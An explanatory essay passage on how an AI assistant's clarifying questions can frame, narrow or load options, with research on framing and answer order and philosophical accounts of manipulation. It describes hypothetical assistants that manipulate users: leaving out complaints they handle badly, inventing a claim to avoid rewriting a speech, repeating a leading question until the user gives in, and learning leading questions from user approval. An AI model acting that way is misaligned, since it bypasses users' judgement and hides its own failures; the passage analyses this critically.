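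Logically equivalent wordings can lead people to make different choices, which psychologists call the framing effect. "Should I keep the offer of a call?" and "Should I remove the offer of a call?" ask for the same decision, but the first presents keeping it as the default. Language models have a related weakness. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models often changed their answers when researchers rephrased a question without changing the facts. A simulated user may therefore also be sensitive to wording, though not necessarily to the same wordings as people.

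#### The options and their order

The evidence on how answer options influence people comes partly from automated systems. Zamani and colleagues compared cases in which Bing had shown the same question and answers, but with two neighbouring answers swapped. If position made no difference, moving an answer to the left would increase its share of clicks about half the time. It did so in 56% of cases with two answers, and in 48% to 54% with five, depending on the position. Longer answers also attracted more clicks. The effects are modest, and the searchers usually knew what they were looking for. Users who can't say what is wrong with an email may be easier to influence, though this is an inference.

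Leaving the right answer out of the options is probably worse than listing it last. In the search study with 89 people, participants clicked on an answer about a quarter of the time when they saw a poor question, even though these questions were usually useless or off topic. Some may have clicked out of curiosity. A click doesn't prove that a question was about the right thing, and neither does a user's reply of "yes, the apology".

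#### Rewriting a loaded question

An assistant might respond to "this is off" with "The friendly greeting works well, so is it just that the apology is a bit long?" The table lists the separate ways this response steers the user.

| Wording | How it steers | A more neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| "The friendly greeting works well" | Makes it awkward to object to the greeting | Leave it out |
| "just" | Implies that there is only one small fault | Leave it out |
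| "the apology is a bit long" | Supplies both the location and the diagnosis | "the apology" |
| No mention of the date or the call | Makes other complaints less likely | Name them, and add "something else" |

The neutral version is "Which part feels off: the greeting, the apology, the date, the offer of a call, or something else?" It takes longer to read than "Is it the greeting?", and it still draws attention to individual sentences when the problem might be the tone of the whole email. A useful compromise is to give a reason for the guess, as in "I suspect the greeting, because it's cheerful for bad news. Is that it, or is it something else?" This still steers the user towards the greeting, but it also gives them a reason they can disagree with.

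### Clarifying and manipulating

Narrowing the options often helps the user, because a list of every conceivable fault would be useless. If the user supplied the date, the assistant has good reason to leave it off the list. Narrowing becomes a problem when the assistant chooses the options for a reason other than what the user is likely to want. For example, it might leave out the apology because it has twice failed to make the apology sound sincere.

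Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Cass Sunstein, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), argues that manipulative influence does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (2019), emphasise that it is hidden. The two accounts differ on whether an assistant manipulates a user by asking "Are you sure it isn't the greeting?" four times until the user gives in. Nothing about this is hidden, but it wears the user down without giving them anything new to think about. The definition used here, steering that bypasses judgement, is closer to Sunstein's and would count it as manipulation.

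Hidden influence is still a useful warning sign. The assistant could consider whether its question would work as well if the user knew why it had chosen that wording. "I suspect the greeting, because it's cheerful for bad news" passes this test easily because it states the reason. "Most people feel a formal speech shows more respect. Shall we keep it formal?" might pass if the claim is true and relevant to the colleague's party. It fails if the assistant made the claim up or mentioned it only to avoid rewriting the speech.

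This is harder to apply to a model that has learned from users' approval to ask leading questions, since it may not intend to mislead anyone. The effect on the user is much the same. Developers therefore can't tell whether a question is manipulative by examining it alone. "Is it the greeting or the apology?" is an honest question if those are the most likely faults, but manipulative if the assistant has learned to leave out the complaints it handles badly.
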